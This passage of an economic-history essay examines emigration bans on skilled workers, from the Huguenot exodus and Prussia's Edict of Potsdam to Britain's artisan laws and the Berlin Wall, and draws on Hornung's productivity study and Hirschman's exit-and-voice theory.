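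Huguenots helped build up cotton printing in western Switzerland. France lifted its own ban on cotton printing in 1759 and got much of the skill back from abroad. Christophe-Philippe Oberkampf, a Protestant of German descent, had worked at Aarau in Switzerland and at Mulhouse, which was then outside France, according to the Musée protestant's *Printed fabrics in Jouy-en-Josas (1762-1843)*. He arrived in France in 1758 speaking no French and turned a small workshop near Versailles into one of the largest factories in Europe, as Gril-Mariotte recounts in *Christophe-Philippe Oberkampf (1738-1815) et l'industrie des toiles peintes en France*. By 1759, the ban had kept French manufacturers from printing cotton legally for some seventy years, and they would have missed most of that practice even if no Protestant had emigrated.

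Diebolt and Huesler report that refugees shared recipes for silk weaving and watchmaking in their letters, which benefited Berlin and Geneva and harmed Lyon and Rouen. Border guards could do little to stop this, since the letter writers had already left France.

### Manufacturers the crown wanted to keep

The Edict of Fontainebleau made no exception for manufacturers, but the crown could be flexible about those whose products it wanted. In 1665 Louis's minister Colbert had commissioned Josse van Robais, a Protestant from the Dutch Republic, to make fine cloth at Abbeville in Picardy so that France could stop importing it. The edict did not close the works. The Michelin Guide's *Abbeville Royal Factory* dates the surviving buildings to 1709–1713 and puts the works' eighteenth-century workforce at 2,500.

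The Abbeville factory was a royal manufactory, meaning it had a charter from the king. Such charters freed a business from guild inspectors and let it employ more workers than guild rules allowed. This must have been especially useful to a Protestant owner at a time when the guilds were closing to Protestants. When about 200 workers went on strike in 1716, soldiers guarded the Van Robais family's house inside the factory, according to HiSCoD, a database of historical social conflicts. Thirty years earlier, soldiers had been moving into Protestant houses to force the occupants to convert. Whether the family had a formal exemption from the religious laws or officials just left it alone, it had good reason to stay.

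Protestant merchants had similar freedom in some ports. According to figures Chambru cites, Protestants made up about 20 per cent of the merchants in Marseille and 50 per cent in La Rochelle during the eighteenth century. Oberkampf's factory became a royal manufactory after Marie-Antoinette visited it in 1781. Protestant worship was still illegal during this period, and Louis XVI did not recognise Protestant marriages until 1787.

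Leaving someone alone removes much of their reason to escape. It is also cheaper than guarding the frontier, and the person may go on working willingly. But if officials leave only a chosen few alone, they have to know whom to choose. The owner of a factory with 2,500 workers was easy to identify, but a journeyman with an unusual gift for dyeing was probably not.

### A national economy and a lead in one trade

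The exodus was small relative to the whole country. Cabanel notes that France had about 20 million people and a high birth rate, and considers the terrible winter of 1709 a far worse blow. If a national economy loses roughly in proportion to the number of workers who leave, France could recover most of the loss within a generation. Chambru's results are consistent with this, as is Scoville's emphasis on war and taxes. Diebolt and Huesler's results suggest that some districts never fully caught up, but they estimate differences of only a few per cent.

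The number of emigrants is a poor measure of what France lost when some of them left. Cabanel names the philosopher Pierre Bayle, the inventor Denis Papin and Marshal Schomberg, one of Louis's best generals, who later commanded William's army in Ireland. All three left because of the Revocation or the persecution leading up to it.

A lead in a particular trade can depend on just as few people. Vauban's complaint about crafts unknown to foreigners was partly about lost monopolies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred French masters are the only people in Europe who can make a certain cloth, and that foreigners pay double for it because they have no choice. If twenty masters emigrate, French output falls by a fifth until new masters replace them, a loss that a census might detect. But once the exiles are making the cloth abroad, the price falls, and the eighty masters who stayed earn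 less for each piece even though their workshops are still open and their skill is intact.

One emigrant master, rather than twenty, might be enough to cause the second loss, given money, helpers and time to train a workforce. A ban that kept the other ninety-nine in France would have preserved nearly all of the country's cloth-making but perhaps none of the extra price.

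## What the receiving states gained, and how long it took

An exiled master craftsman needed money, helpers and several years to start again abroad. Protestant rulers offered the money and helpers, hoping to acquire French industries that their own states lacked. The fullest records come from Brandenburg-Prussia, a poor and thinly populated state in northern Germany. Its textile industry benefited from the Huguenots, but the first decades were mostly disappointing, and the best evidence of a gain dates from 1802.

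### The Edict of Potsdam

Frederick William ruled Brandenburg-Prussia as its elector, one of the princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor. He was a Calvinist like the Huguenots, although most of his subjects were Lutheran. He also needed people, because the Thirty Years' War of 1618–1648 and the plague that came with it had emptied many of his towns. The population did not recover until the middle of the 18th century.

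Frederick William of Brandenburg invited the Huguenots to settle in his lands exactly three weeks after Louis XIV signed the Revocation. His Edict of Potsdam is dated 29 October 1685, which was 8 November in France because Brandenburg's calendar was ten days behind. (Lachenicht, in *Protecting Refugees in Early Modern Europe and the Atlantic World?*, gives both dates.)

The *Edict of Potsdam*, translated in German History in Documents and Images, offered generous and practical terms to refugees, though not to Catholics. The elector's agents in Amsterdam would put refugees on ships to Hamburg. Agents in Frankfurt and Cologne would provide money, passports and passage down the Rhine. Refugees could bring in their belongings and merchandise duty-free. They could own an abandoned house, with free timber and lime to repair it, and the former owner would be compensated. For six years, or ten if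 they built on empty land, they would pay no tax except the ordinary excise. They could join a town's crafts without paying a fee, and anyone who wanted to manufacture cloth or hats would get help with money and equipment. Each town would have a French pastor.

Later accounts give other lengths for the tax exemption. The Hugenottenmuseum's *The Edict of Potsdam of 29th October 1685* gives twelve years, and Hornung gives fifteen. Hornung adds that the financial help came as loans, repayable once a business made a profit.

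An offer like this made it easier for a family to leave France, because Frederick William was giving away houses to people whose property Louis had confiscated and would pay for much of their expensive journey. The edict circulated widely in Switzerland and the German states, and smugglers took copies into France, according to the Musée protestant's *The Huguenot Refuge in Brandenburg*.

Between 16,000 and 20,000 Huguenots came to Brandenburg-Prussia, which had about 1.5 million people. More than 5,000 of them settled in and around Berlin, where they made up as much as a fifth of the population. The wealthiest refugees had mostly gone to England or the Dutch Republic, and some of those who reached Brandenburg arrived half naked. But they had useful trades. By one estimate that Hornung cites, 45 per cent were small artisans and craftsmen, 20 per cent were workers and apprentices, and only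 15 per cent were farmers. This was partly because the elector began to turn away unskilled Huguenots in February 1686, much as a modern government might limit visas to skilled workers.

Carl, the landgrave of Hesse-Kassel, had also invited Calvinist artisans and manufacturers in April 1685, six months before the Revocation, offering them ten years free of tax. Lachenicht notes that he mentioned persecution only in a second edict that December. In 1689 William III promised refugees in England help with their trades, but not the separate courts and legal status they had in Brandenburg. Dutch towns offered citizenship and entry to the guilds, then withdrew some of these privileges in the early eighteenth century. The Swiss offered no special privileges and tried to move many of the refugees on.

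*Background of the Huguenot Migration* points out that the further a state lagged behind France economically, the more it generally offered refugees. The refugees knew this, and their representatives compared terms across Europe and bargained with rulers' envoys in Frankfurt.

### Disappointing first decades

One Prussian king was pleased with the results. When he was asked whether he had managed to restore Magdeburg, which the war had almost completely destroyed, he replied that the town had stood idle for forty years, and that all its buildings had filled up within eighteen years of the refugees' arrival. In 1709 the town council found that the refugees' economic activity was worth far more than the state had spent on them. A historian has since used the council's figures to estimate an annual return of ten thalers per Huguenot across all the Prussian colonies, roughly what the state collected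 in tax from a native Prussian.

Most of the manufactories that the Prussian rulers subsidised did badly. The rulers favoured luxury goods, which few Prussians could afford, and many of the businesses closed soon after the subsidies ended. Stockings were the exception, because ordinary people wanted them. Some Lutherans and Catholics also refused to buy from Calvinists. A 1769 list of Prussian manufactories gives the founding dates of 402 textile businesses. Only one was founded before 1700, and the average founding date was 1754.

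Accounts of what the receiving states gained are the clearest case of historians overstating the refugees' role. Nineteenth-century writers remembered the migration as a triumph, and the economist Friedrich List wrote that Germany owed its first progress in manufacturing to the Revocation. As late as 1977, a contributor to *The Cambridge Economic History of Europe* wrote that nobody had ever disputed that England, Prussia and the northern Netherlands had made enormous gains. Much of the early testimony came from people with a reason to exaggerate. For example, an often-cited list crediting the Huguenots with bringing 46 new trades to Brandenburg was compiled on the king's orders. Lachenicht (2007), in *Huguenot Immigrants and the Formation of National Identities, 1548–1787*, shows that historians in the host countries portrayed the refugees favourably as part of their own national story.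 More recent historians consider the economic stimulus in the German states quite modest, according to *Background of the Huguenot Migration*.

Scoville, who doubted that the exodus had ruined France, also denied in *The Huguenots and the Diffusion of Technology. I* (1952) that France's neighbours had gained immediately. Hornung summarises him as finding that the refugees neither sped up England's economic growth nor closed the technological gap between Germany and its western neighbours. His evidence was anecdotal, but the failure of the Berlin manufactories supports his conclusion. He did think that, over time, the benefits had easily repaid the cost of taking the refugees in.

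### Prussian cloth in 1802

Hornung looked for those later benefits by testing whether textile manufactories in 1802 were more productive in towns where many Huguenots had settled a century before.

Prussia was the only host state whose officials kept exact records of the refugees. Every year they listed the French people living in each colony, with their occupations and the size of their households. Hornung used the list for 1700. He measured productivity with a government register of 1802, which covers 750 textile manufactories in 342 towns. (A manufactory made goods for general sale rather than to order, as a craftsman did.) The register gives the number of workers and looms in most of the manufactories, and the value of their raw materials and output.

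His basic equation, slightly simplified, is

log(output) = *a* + *b*₁ log(workers) + *b*₂ log(looms) + *b*₃ log(materials) + *φ* × (Huguenot share) + other features of the town

The Huguenot share is the number of Huguenots in 1700 divided by the town's population in 1730, the date of the first extensive census. The other features include the town's size, its religious make-up and the number of merino sheep nearby. The main coefficient, *φ*, measures how much more a manufactory produced, from the same workers, looms and materials, if its town had taken in more Huguenots.

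In the fullest version, *φ* is 1.459. If a manufactory in a town without any Huguenots made cloth worth 10,000 thalers a year, an identical one in a town where one person in a hundred had been a Huguenot would be expected to make about 1.5 per cent more, or 10,150 thalers. The average share among towns that had a colony was 5.8 per cent, which implies nearly 10,900 thalers. Productivity in European agriculture grew by only about 0.2 per cent a year in this period, so a gap of 9 per cent equals about forty years of growth at that rate.

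When Hornung leaves out workers, looms and materials, *φ* rises to 9.7, because manufactories in Huguenot towns were also bigger. The lower figure is safer, since a town like Berlin had big manufactories for many reasons, but it may be too low if the refugees' methods helped businesses grow.

### Using the war as a lottery

These estimates could mislead if the Huguenots settled in towns that were going to prosper anyway. Ideally, Frederick William would have assigned each family to a town by lot. Towns with many Huguenots would then have started out much like the others, and any later difference would be due to the refugees.

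In place of random assignment, Hornung uses an *instrumental variable*, which is something that affected how many Huguenots a town received but did not otherwise affect how productive its manufactories were in 1802. His instrument is the share of population each town lost in the Thirty Years' War.

Those losses did affect where people settled. The Edict of Potsdam let refugees choose a town but recommended nine, and officials steered people to places with empty houses. One commander put all the refugees from Champagne in four Westphalian towns. When a whole colony had to flee Mannheim in 1689, the elector suggested three towns. Two delegates inspected them and chose Magdeburg, where plague had killed another 2,650 people in 1683.

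The second requirement, that the losses had no other influence, is harder to establish. Hornung argues that plague caused many of the deaths and struck towns regardless of their prospects. He compared each town's population losses with its size before the war, its position on rivers and trade routes, its distance from other towns, its altitude and the age of its charter. None of these was significantly related to the losses. But he had figures for at most 71 towns, and tests on a sample that small could easily miss a moderate relationship.

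Hornung first estimates how many more Huguenots a town received for each extra percentage point of population it had lost. He then relates productivity only to the Huguenot share predicted by those losses, ignoring differences that arose for other reasons. With one instrument, this amounts to dividing the difference in productivity by the difference in Huguenot share. His main figures imply that a town that had lost an extra 50 per cent of its population had a Huguenot share about 5 points higher, and that its manufactories produced about 8.4 per cent more from the same inputs. Dividing 8.4 by 5 gives about 1.7 per cent more output for each point of Huguenot share.

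| Method | Manufactories | Towns | Extra output per point of Huguenot share | Strength of instrument (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all available towns | 693 | 302 | 1.5% | – |
| Ordinary, only towns with war records | 186 | 71 | 1.6% | – |
| Instrumental, war losses from one handbook | 150 | 57 | 3.5% | 3.7 |
| Instrumental, same handbook, adjusted to common dates | 150 | 57 | 3.4% | 4.8 |
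| Instrumental, average of three sources | 186 | 71 | 1.7% | 5.7 |

The estimate in the last row is close to the ordinary estimates, which suggests that the Huguenots had not just gone to the most promising towns, but it is imprecise, with a margin of error from about zero to 3.3 per cent. The F statistic measures how well the war losses predict settlement. Economists usually want it to be at least 10, because a weak instrument can produce estimates that are badly wrong. It rises to 15.4 when Hornung counts the Huguenots who worked in textiles instead of using the Huguenot share of the population. By both methods, twice as many Huguenot textile workers in 1700 went with about 5 per cent more output in 1802.

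### Tests and a caveat

In the most persuasive test, Hornung ran the same analysis on 694 manufactories outside textiles and found no significant effect. If the Huguenots had merely ended up in good towns, the tanneries and tobacco works there should have been more productive too. Soap was the one exception, but the sample had only 21 soap makers, and Huguenots in Brandenburg had made soap for washing wool.

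Several other explanations also fail to account for the result. Twenty-four towns had a nationally important cloth trade before the refugees came, but allowing for this barely changed the estimate. Leaving out Berlin and Magdeburg, which had the largest colonies, made little difference. The manufactories in Huguenot towns were not simply making more expensive goods, since the ordinary estimate hardly changed when Hornung allowed for price. Productivity also fell with distance from the nearest colony, as one would expect if people had to learn the methods in person.

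Another possibility is that Huguenot families sold more because they had relatives in Amsterdam and London. Hornung doubts this, because such connections should have helped most in the early years, when the refugees' businesses were failing.

Hornung's main caveat is that the population losses themselves may have made towns more productive later, for reasons unconnected with the Huguenots, which he accepts he cannot rule out. A town that lost half its people to plague still had its streets, houses and market rights, and wages may have risen because workers were scarce. In that case, the war losses did not in effect select towns at random, and he says the study shows the effect of bringing skilled immigrants to a place with "underused economic potential".

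The study also compares towns that had Huguenots with towns that did not, rather than with towns that received other settlers. Dutch or Swiss families moving into the empty houses might have had the same effect. The absence of any effect on tanneries makes this less likely, but it does not rule out that Dutch weavers would have done as much as French ones.

### Why it took so long

Scoville's earlier article, *Minority Migrations and the Diffusion of Technology* (1951), suggests how he and Hornung can both be right. In it he distinguished the first use of a new method from its diffusion, in which it gradually replaces the old one. His example was the automatic bottle machine. Businessmen in Toledo, Ohio, first showed that it could make money, and it displaced hand-blown glass elsewhere only later. A Huguenot who set up a stocking loom in Berlin in the 1690s was at the first stage. The Prussian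 stocking industry changed only when enough Prussians could also use the loom.

Frederick William tried to speed this up. Some refugees who asked for money to start a manufactory had to agree to teach local apprentices, and officials in Halle publicly urged citizens to apprentice their children to French manufacturers. When a subsidised manufactory failed, its former apprentices still knew the work, and smaller craftsmen, most of them Huguenots, bought or rented the equipment and usually did better with it.

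But some of the privileges that attracted the refugees also kept them apart from the people they were supposed to teach. They had their own churches, schools and, in the larger colonies, courts. According to *Background of the Huguenot Migration*, they did not commonly marry Germans or give up French as their main language until the second half of the eighteenth century. Guild masters resented competitors who were exempt from guild rules. Hornung found few documented cases of one person teaching another, and he leaves open exactly how the methods survived for a century.

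The Huguenot share of a town's population in 1700 predicts productivity in 1802, but the share in 1795 does not. This fits the idea that other Prussians had learned the Huguenots' skills by then, so the number of Huguenots still in a town no longer mattered. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the lists covered only members of the Huguenot colonies, and many families had left them.

The measured gain was also small. The average manufactory in Hornung's sample was in a town where Huguenots had made up 1.1 per cent of the population. Each percentage point went with 1.5 per cent more output, so the average gain was less than 2 per cent more output from the same inputs, in one industry, after a hundred years. The true figure is probably higher, since Huguenot methods also reached towns without a colony, which the comparison cannot capture. Even so, nobody looking at Prussia's economy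 as a whole in 1710 would have noticed a change of this size, and Scoville was looking for effects on whole economies.

An exit ban that only delayed a weaver's escape by two or three years would have done little to protect France if Prussia needed decades to learn from him. Keeping him in France for good might have done more. People whose skills did not have to be taught could be useful sooner. An officer could help a new army within weeks, and the Musée protestant notes that Prussia gained many officers, some of them experts in fortification.

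### England, Ireland and the Cape

England took in about 40,000 Huguenots, at least twice as many as Brandenburg-Prussia, but it had less to learn from them because its economy was already highly developed. Its rulers also expected a smaller benefit. Scoville found that the refugees improved the quality of English goods and spread techniques that French manufacturers had kept secret. This helped particular trades, but in his view English growth did not speed up.

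Ireland was more like Prussia. Both countries were economically backward, and Ireland had lost about 40 per cent of its population to the famine and plague brought by Cromwell's conquest of 1649–1653. About 10,000 Huguenots settled there. Parliament in Dublin had offered foreign Protestants naturalisation since 1662, and William III renewed the invitation after reconquering the country in 1691. According to Scoville, the refugees introduced new ways of spinning and weaving flax and greatly influenced the linen industry. Ireland benefited sooner than Brandenburg did. Louis Crommelin's colony was already exporting linen while Berlin's luxury workshops were still short of customers.

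The smallest of these groups was in South Africa, where about 200 Huguenots settled in the Dutch colony at the Cape. The economists Johan Fourie and Dieter von Fintel, whose 2011 paper Hornung cites, found that they kept an advantage in making wine throughout the eighteenth century. This suggests that 200 people can be enough to establish a lasting lead, and that their neighbours were slow to catch up. In Prussia the refugees' skills seem to have spread beyond their descendants, while at the Cape much of the skill apparently stayed with them, so the colony got better wine from only some of its farms.

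### What a host needed

A receiving state could gain skills only if the refugees knew something the locals did not. Prussians had been knitting stockings by hand before the Huguenots brought the loom, whereas England already had most of what the refugees could offer. But a large gap in knowledge could slow the gains. Scoville thought the speed of diffusion depended on the size of the gap and on how much contact the two groups had. Hornung suggests that Prussia was so far behind France that it could not immediately use much of what the refugees knew.

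The Huguenots also needed a reason to come and to stay. Frederick William worried that they would leave if they felt unwelcome, so he let them have their own communities. Lutheran Saxony and Denmark wanted Huguenot craftsmen too, but their clergy distrusted Calvinists, and neither state let the Huguenots worship in public. Denmark and Sweden together received only about 2,000. Distance from France must explain some of the low number, though Brandenburg was also far away.

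Materials and customers were harder for a ruler to arrange. Frederick William wanted a silk industry, so he had mulberry trees planted in schoolyards to feed silkworms, but he could not make Prussians rich enough to buy silk. Irish linen did not depend on Irish buyers because merchants could sell it in London. In Prussia, a market for finer cloth may not have developed until the country was richer.

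Finally, for the gain to last, someone had to learn the trade from the refugees. A refugee who worked alone and died without an apprentice left the host with only a few years of good cloth. Contracts that required teaching were therefore probably a better use of the elector's money than the manufactories. They would also have made it harder for France to reverse its loss by luring the master home, since the apprentices would have stayed in Prussia.

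## Other exit controls: which ones held and which failed

Louis XIV persecuted the same people he forbade to leave, so the French case is a poor guide to how an exit ban affects people who would move only for better pay. Britain's ban on the emigration of skilled workmen, in force from 1719 to 1824, is a closer comparison. East Germany is useful because its government enforced an exit ban far more thoroughly than Louis did, and because there are yearly figures for departures before and after it did so.

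### Britain's laws against emigrating artisans

Shortly before 1719 John Law, a Scottish financier with great influence in France, recruited 200 to 300 British people, counting wives and apprentices, to work there. Parliament responded with a law against luring artisans abroad, and passed a harsher one in 1750. Artisans were still leaving in April 1814, when the government printed a reminder of the penalties in The Gazette, its official newspaper. The transcription in Luddite Bicentenary's *12th April 1814* (2014) lists them:

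- A recruiter faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison under the first law. The second raised this to £500 and a year in prison for each artisan, and to £1,000 and two years for a repeat offence.
- An artisan already working abroad had six months to come home after a warning from a British diplomat. If he stayed, he forfeited his land and goods in Britain, could no longer inherit there and became an alien.
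- An artisan who was preparing to leave could go to gaol on the oath of one witness, unless he gave a financial guarantee.
- Anyone who shipped textile tools abroad lost the tools and owed £200. Later laws extended this to cotton, iron and steel machinery, and even to models and plans of it.

An artisan who left therefore risked much less than a Huguenot did, and a man with no property in Britain risked almost nothing once he was abroad. The heaviest penalties fell on recruiters, which was sensible because a recruiter might take dozens of workers and had to approach strangers, any of whom could report him.

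The laws had some effect against recruiters. Diplomats' warnings brought many of Law's workers home, although some of the organisers later returned to France. In 1798–99 a court tried the businessman Lieven Bauwens and his British associates for recruiting workers for France, allegedly by telling the workers they were going to Hamburg. J. R. Harris, a historian of industrial espionage, found that several French agents were very worried about arrest.

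Stopping the artisans themselves was much harder. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the effort, and concluded that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. One difficulty was that the ban applied only to skilled workers. About 100,000 people left Ulster for the United States between 1783 and 1812, and officials at the ports had to tell the weavers from the labourers.

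Passengers had to swear an oath at the customs house, so an artisan could leave if he was willing to lie. When Samuel Mearbeck reached Boston with his cutlery tools, American customs officers asked how he had left England without swearing falsely. He answered with a line from a satirical poem: "He that imposes an oath makes it," not the man who takes it for convenience. Jeremy found few documented cases like this, but successful perjury would rarely be recorded. He also found that the Board of Trade largely stopped blocking emigrants after about 1807.

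The Board sometimes tried giving people a reason to stay instead. When unemployed arms workers in Birmingham wanted to take their tools to America in 1812, it suggested that the army's supply department find them work.

### Did the British ban keep anyone at home?

Harris traced about 1,000 skilled workers and manufacturers who moved from Britain to France from 1710 to 1800. That is roughly eleven a year, whereas about 7,000 Huguenots a year left France at the height of their exodus. He must have missed many people who left no record, but the total was probably still small. Britain's ban may have kept it low, or few artisans may have wanted to go. In 1824 the economist John Ramsay McCulloch argued that few wanted to go, because continental wages were low and foreign customs and languages put people off.

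Parliament repealed the ban in June 1824, and thousands of British industrial workers went to the Continent over the following decades. Their numbers are a poor measure of how many people the ban had held back, because peace had returned only in 1815 and continental industry was growing quickly, so many of them would have had no job to go to earlier. Some employers also recruited British workers while the ban was still in force. Georges Dufaud, a French ironmaster, began bringing over workers from Wales in 1820 and eventually hired about fifty, mostly *puddlers*, who refined molten iron by stirring it in a furnace.

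Dufaud needed British workers because the skill was hard to learn. He told a French government inquiry in 1829 that his French puddlers, who had started at 22 to 25, wasted more fuel and iron than men who had grown up with the work. He thought their children would be as good as the British. The inquiry was about whether to keep high duties on British iron, so he had a reason to stress his costs. His son complained that they paid far more than Welsh wages and still got the worst of the Welsh workers.

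The ban clearly did harm by discouraging artisans abroad from coming back. The parliamentary committee that recommended repeal reported that many of them wrongly believed they had already broken the law and would be punished at home, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. In the February 1824 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, William Huskisson, the president of the Board of Trade, said he knew of British masters and workmen in French factories who would gladly have returned when trade there was bad. He said the law "had led to nothing else but perjury". The committee also found that artisans did not clearly understand the penalties but resented them because a rich man could freely take his capital abroad.

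Parliament continued to restrict machinery exports until 1843, so for nineteen years a machine-builder could legally leave Britain but often could not take his machines. An MP argued that the restrictions encouraged the most useful machinists to emigrate (Hansard, December 1826). Customs officers had great difficulty telling which machines to stop (Hansard debate, February 1825). From 1825 the Board of Trade could license exports. It received 2,098 applications and refused about a tenth, mostly to protect manufacturers from European and American competitors.

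Jeremy traced this odd arrangement to a disagreement about where the technology was located. Joseph Hume, the MP who led the campaign for repeal, thought that new machine tools would soon let people build the same machines in Paris. Manchester's machine-makers did not think emigrating artisans could reproduce their work, because it was divided among so many specialised trades. If they were right, exporting a complete machine was a greater risk than letting an individual artisan emigrate.

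### Samuel Slater

The best-known emigrant was Samuel Slater, a farmer's son from Belper in Derbyshire. In 1782 he became an apprentice to Jedediah Strutt, who owned one of the first mills to spin cotton with Richard Arkwright's water-powered frame, and he learned the whole process there. He knew that exporting the designs was illegal, so he memorised what he could and sailed to New York in 1789, aged 21, with no written designs for customs officers to seize.

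Moses Brown, a Rhode Island businessman, had a spinning frame built on Arkwright's pattern, but nobody could make it work. Slater offered his services, told Brown that the machinery was useless as it stood, and signed a contract in 1790. Brown's firm would pay for new machines, and Slater would get half their value and half the profits, terms that a young man just out of an apprenticeship could hardly have expected in Derbyshire.

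The hardware had reached America before Slater did, but it took someone who had worked with it to get it running. Slater remembered how the machines worked, but he also needed someone to make the parts. Rhode Island had few mechanics, and he had great trouble finding one until he met Oziel Wilkinson and his son David, who made the ironwork with hand tools. Slater and Brown opened their first factory in Pawtucket in 1793.

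By 1810 the United States had about fifty cotton-yarn mills, and by 1815 there were 140 within thirty miles of Providence. This was much faster than the spread of Huguenot methods in Prussia, but it was not all due to Slater. An American embargo in 1807 and then a war with Britain cut off imported cloth and yarn, which gave local mills a market. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, a study of the Philadelphia region, Jeremy found that market forces and technical constraints helped determine which British methods arrived and when. Still, Slater started an industry that Parliament had spent seventy years trying to keep at home. He owned thirteen mills when he died, so losing any property he had left in Derbyshire would have been a small loss to him.

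### Murano

Venice's controls on its glassmakers are the most famous attempt to keep a craft secret, but the least reliable case for this comparison. In 1291 the republic ordered glass furnaces out of the city, mainly because of the risk of fire, and the industry settled on the island of Murano. Venice also forbade its glassmakers to practise their trade abroad, but many did, and by the late sixteenth century workshops in Antwerp and London were making Venetian-style glass. In the 1660s Louis XIV's minister Colbert lured mirror-makers from Murano to Paris. Popular histories add that Venice sent assassins after runaways. Two of Colbert's Venetians died suddenly, and people suspected poison, but nobody proved it.

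### East Germany before and after the Wall

East Germany, formally the German Democratic Republic, was founded as a communist state in the Soviet occupation zone in 1949. By August 1961, about 2.7 million people had left it for West Germany. Including those who had left the zone between the end of the war and 1949, the loss was about a fifth of the zone's 1946 population, roughly the share of Huguenots who left France.

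Around half of the East German refugees were under 25, according to the City of Berlin's *Construction of the Berlin Wall*. Most were ordinary workers and their families. People in technical occupations made up only 2.9 per cent of the refugees in the first half of 1961, up from 1.9 per cent in 1952–57, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Occupational Breakdown of Refugee Movement in Percentages*.

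Specialists were a small percentage of the people who left, but so many people left that the number of specialists was still large. *The Bone in Russia's Throat*, an article from the period in the American magazine Time, reported that more than 16,000 engineers had left since 1954, along with 5,107 doctors, dentists and vets over six years, and 912 university teachers. At one hydraulic-equipment plant in Saxony, seventeen leading engineers left together and took all the blueprints, so the plant lost both tacit and codified knowledge.

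East Germany made its long border with West Germany dangerous to cross in the early 1950s, and in 1957 it introduced severe penalties for "flight from the republic", according to Country Studies, an American reference series. But anyone could still take public transport from East Berlin to West Berlin, where officials registered refugees and flew them to West Germany. About half a million people crossed between the two parts of the city every day, in both directions, so guards could not easily tell an emigrant from someone going to work or visiting relatives.

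The number of refugees fell from 262,000 in 1957 to 144,000 in 1959, then rose to 199,000 in 1960 with the penalties still in force, according to *The Age Distribution of Refugees from the Soviet Occupation Zone* (German History in Documents and Images). The penalties may have deterred some people for a while, but they did not end the exodus.

East Germany's exit controls held once it closed the route through West Berlin. Early on 13 August 1961, police, militia and soldiers sealed off West Berlin. They stopped the trains between the two halves of the city and left only 12 of the 81 street crossings open, and ten days later they cut that number to seven (*A Wall Through Berlin*, 2023). The barrier was barbed wire at first and later a concrete wall, and border guards shot people who tried to get over it.

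Many East Germans expected the border to close. In July 1961, 30,415 people applied for emergency accommodation in the West, according to The Berlin Wall's *Berlin before the Wall*, compared with an average of under 17,000 refugees a month in 1960. In June, the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, had publicly denied that anyone intended to build a wall. If people expect an exit ban, some who were undecided will leave while they can.

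In 1962, 21,000 refugees from East Germany reached the West, less than a tenth of the yearly average for 1950–60. The number fell less among people over 65, whose share of the refugees rose from 7 per cent in 1961 to a quarter in 1962. East Germany was fairly willing to let pensioners go. Most of the people it allowed to leave after 1961 were of retirement age, according to *Refugee Movement*, from German History in Documents and Images.

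The Berlin Wall provides something close to the comparison that is missing for France. Within a few weeks it greatly raised the chance of capture, *p* in the formula used earlier for the Huguenots, while life in East Germany and the attractions of West Germany stayed much the same. The law of 1957 had raised the penalty, *F*, but this made little difference while *p* was close to zero on a Berlin train.

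### What people do when they cannot leave

Even when an exit ban keeps people in the country, the state still has to keep them working, and their reasons for wanting to leave remain. The usual terms for this problem come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote in 1970 that people unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a state can leave (*exit*) or stay and complain (*voice*).

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman originally argued that exit and voice mostly compete. If people can leave easily, fewer will protest, so exit works like a safety valve. Exit damages voice most when the first to leave are, in his words, the "most valuable members of an organization", because they would have been the most effective critics. A government that bans exit should therefore expect discontent to build up.

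East Germany suppressed voice as well as exit. With both blocked, much of the discontent took quieter forms. Kopstein argues in *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany* that otherwise powerless workers wore the state down over four decades through everyday resistance. He compares them to peasants who resist by working slowly and evading orders, acts that are trivial one at a time but can ruin a policy when thousands of people do them. A wall cannot enforce the third meaning of keeping expertise, that a person goes on working well. However, the four decades Kopstein describes began before the border closed in 1961, so the closure cannot be the whole cause of the resistance.

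Mueller's *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* describes collective attempts to leave East Germany and argues that such attempts are often the only joint action open to ordinary people under an authoritarian regime.

A formal model by the political scientist Scott Gehlbach suggests another drawback of exit bans. In his model, people with a voice in policy get a share of whatever the leadership gains by persuading them to stay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer's departure would cost the state 10, and that a better laboratory, costing 4, would keep her. Building it creates a joint gain of 6, and she can bargain for part of that. If she cannot leave, the state has much less reason to build the laboratory. Her work may suffer as a result, and officials may never learn why.

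By the time East Germany collapsed, its output per person was less than half of West Germany's, although the two regions had been at similar levels before the Second World War. We cannot confidently blame the exit ban for much of this gap, because central planning and the Soviet Union's removal of factory equipment after the war did great damage. At most, we can conclude that keeping its workforce for 28 years did not let East Germany catch up.

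In 1989 East Germans began leaving in large numbers again, many of them through Hungary, which had opened its border with Austria. According to the safety-valve theory, this should have weakened the protests at home. Instead the demonstrations grew, and together the two brought the government down. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, revised his account to allow exit and voice to reinforce each other. He credited Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig, with pointing out that the events contradicted the original model. (They were not quite the first such sign. Departures had also peaked in 1953, the year of a workers' uprising.)

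Demonstrators in 1989 chanted both "We want out" and "We're staying here". Activists later told Hirschman that the second slogan could mean "you won't get rid of us". Six Foot Turkey's *We want out/We're staying put* (2021), a blog essay on his revision, says that the same people often shouted both. However, a Berlin newspaper reported in September 1989 that would-be emigrants and those who meant to stay marched separately in Leipzig. The essay also suggests that an open exit might encourage protest because people take more risks when they know they can escape if things go wrong. Leaving can also be a protest, as when AI staff resign over safety.

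East Germany's collapse caught many specialists off guard, according to the publisher's account of *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff 2006). The closed border may have contributed to their surprise. In the 1950s anyone could follow discontent in East Germany from the monthly count of refugees, but after 1961 that count was low whatever people thought of the government.

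### Comparing the cases

Venice is missing from the table because too little is certain about how it enforced its rules. East Germany appears twice.

| | Reason to leave | Chance of being stopped | Penalty | What employers or hosts abroad offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France after 1685 | Severe persecution | Real, but many routes stayed open | Galleys, prison, loss of property | Tax relief, houses, start-up money | About a fifth of Huguenots left |
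| Britain, 1719–1824 | Better pay | Low for artisans, higher for recruiters | Loss of property and nationality; prison for recruiters | High wages, sometimes a share of the business | Fairly few left, but determined artisans got out |
| East Germany, 1957 to August 1961 | Politics and living standards | Low through Berlin | Severe | Work and citizenship in West Germany | 144,000 to 262,000 left a year |
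| East Germany after August 1961 | The same | Very high | Severe, with a risk of being shot | The same | 21,000 left in 1962 |

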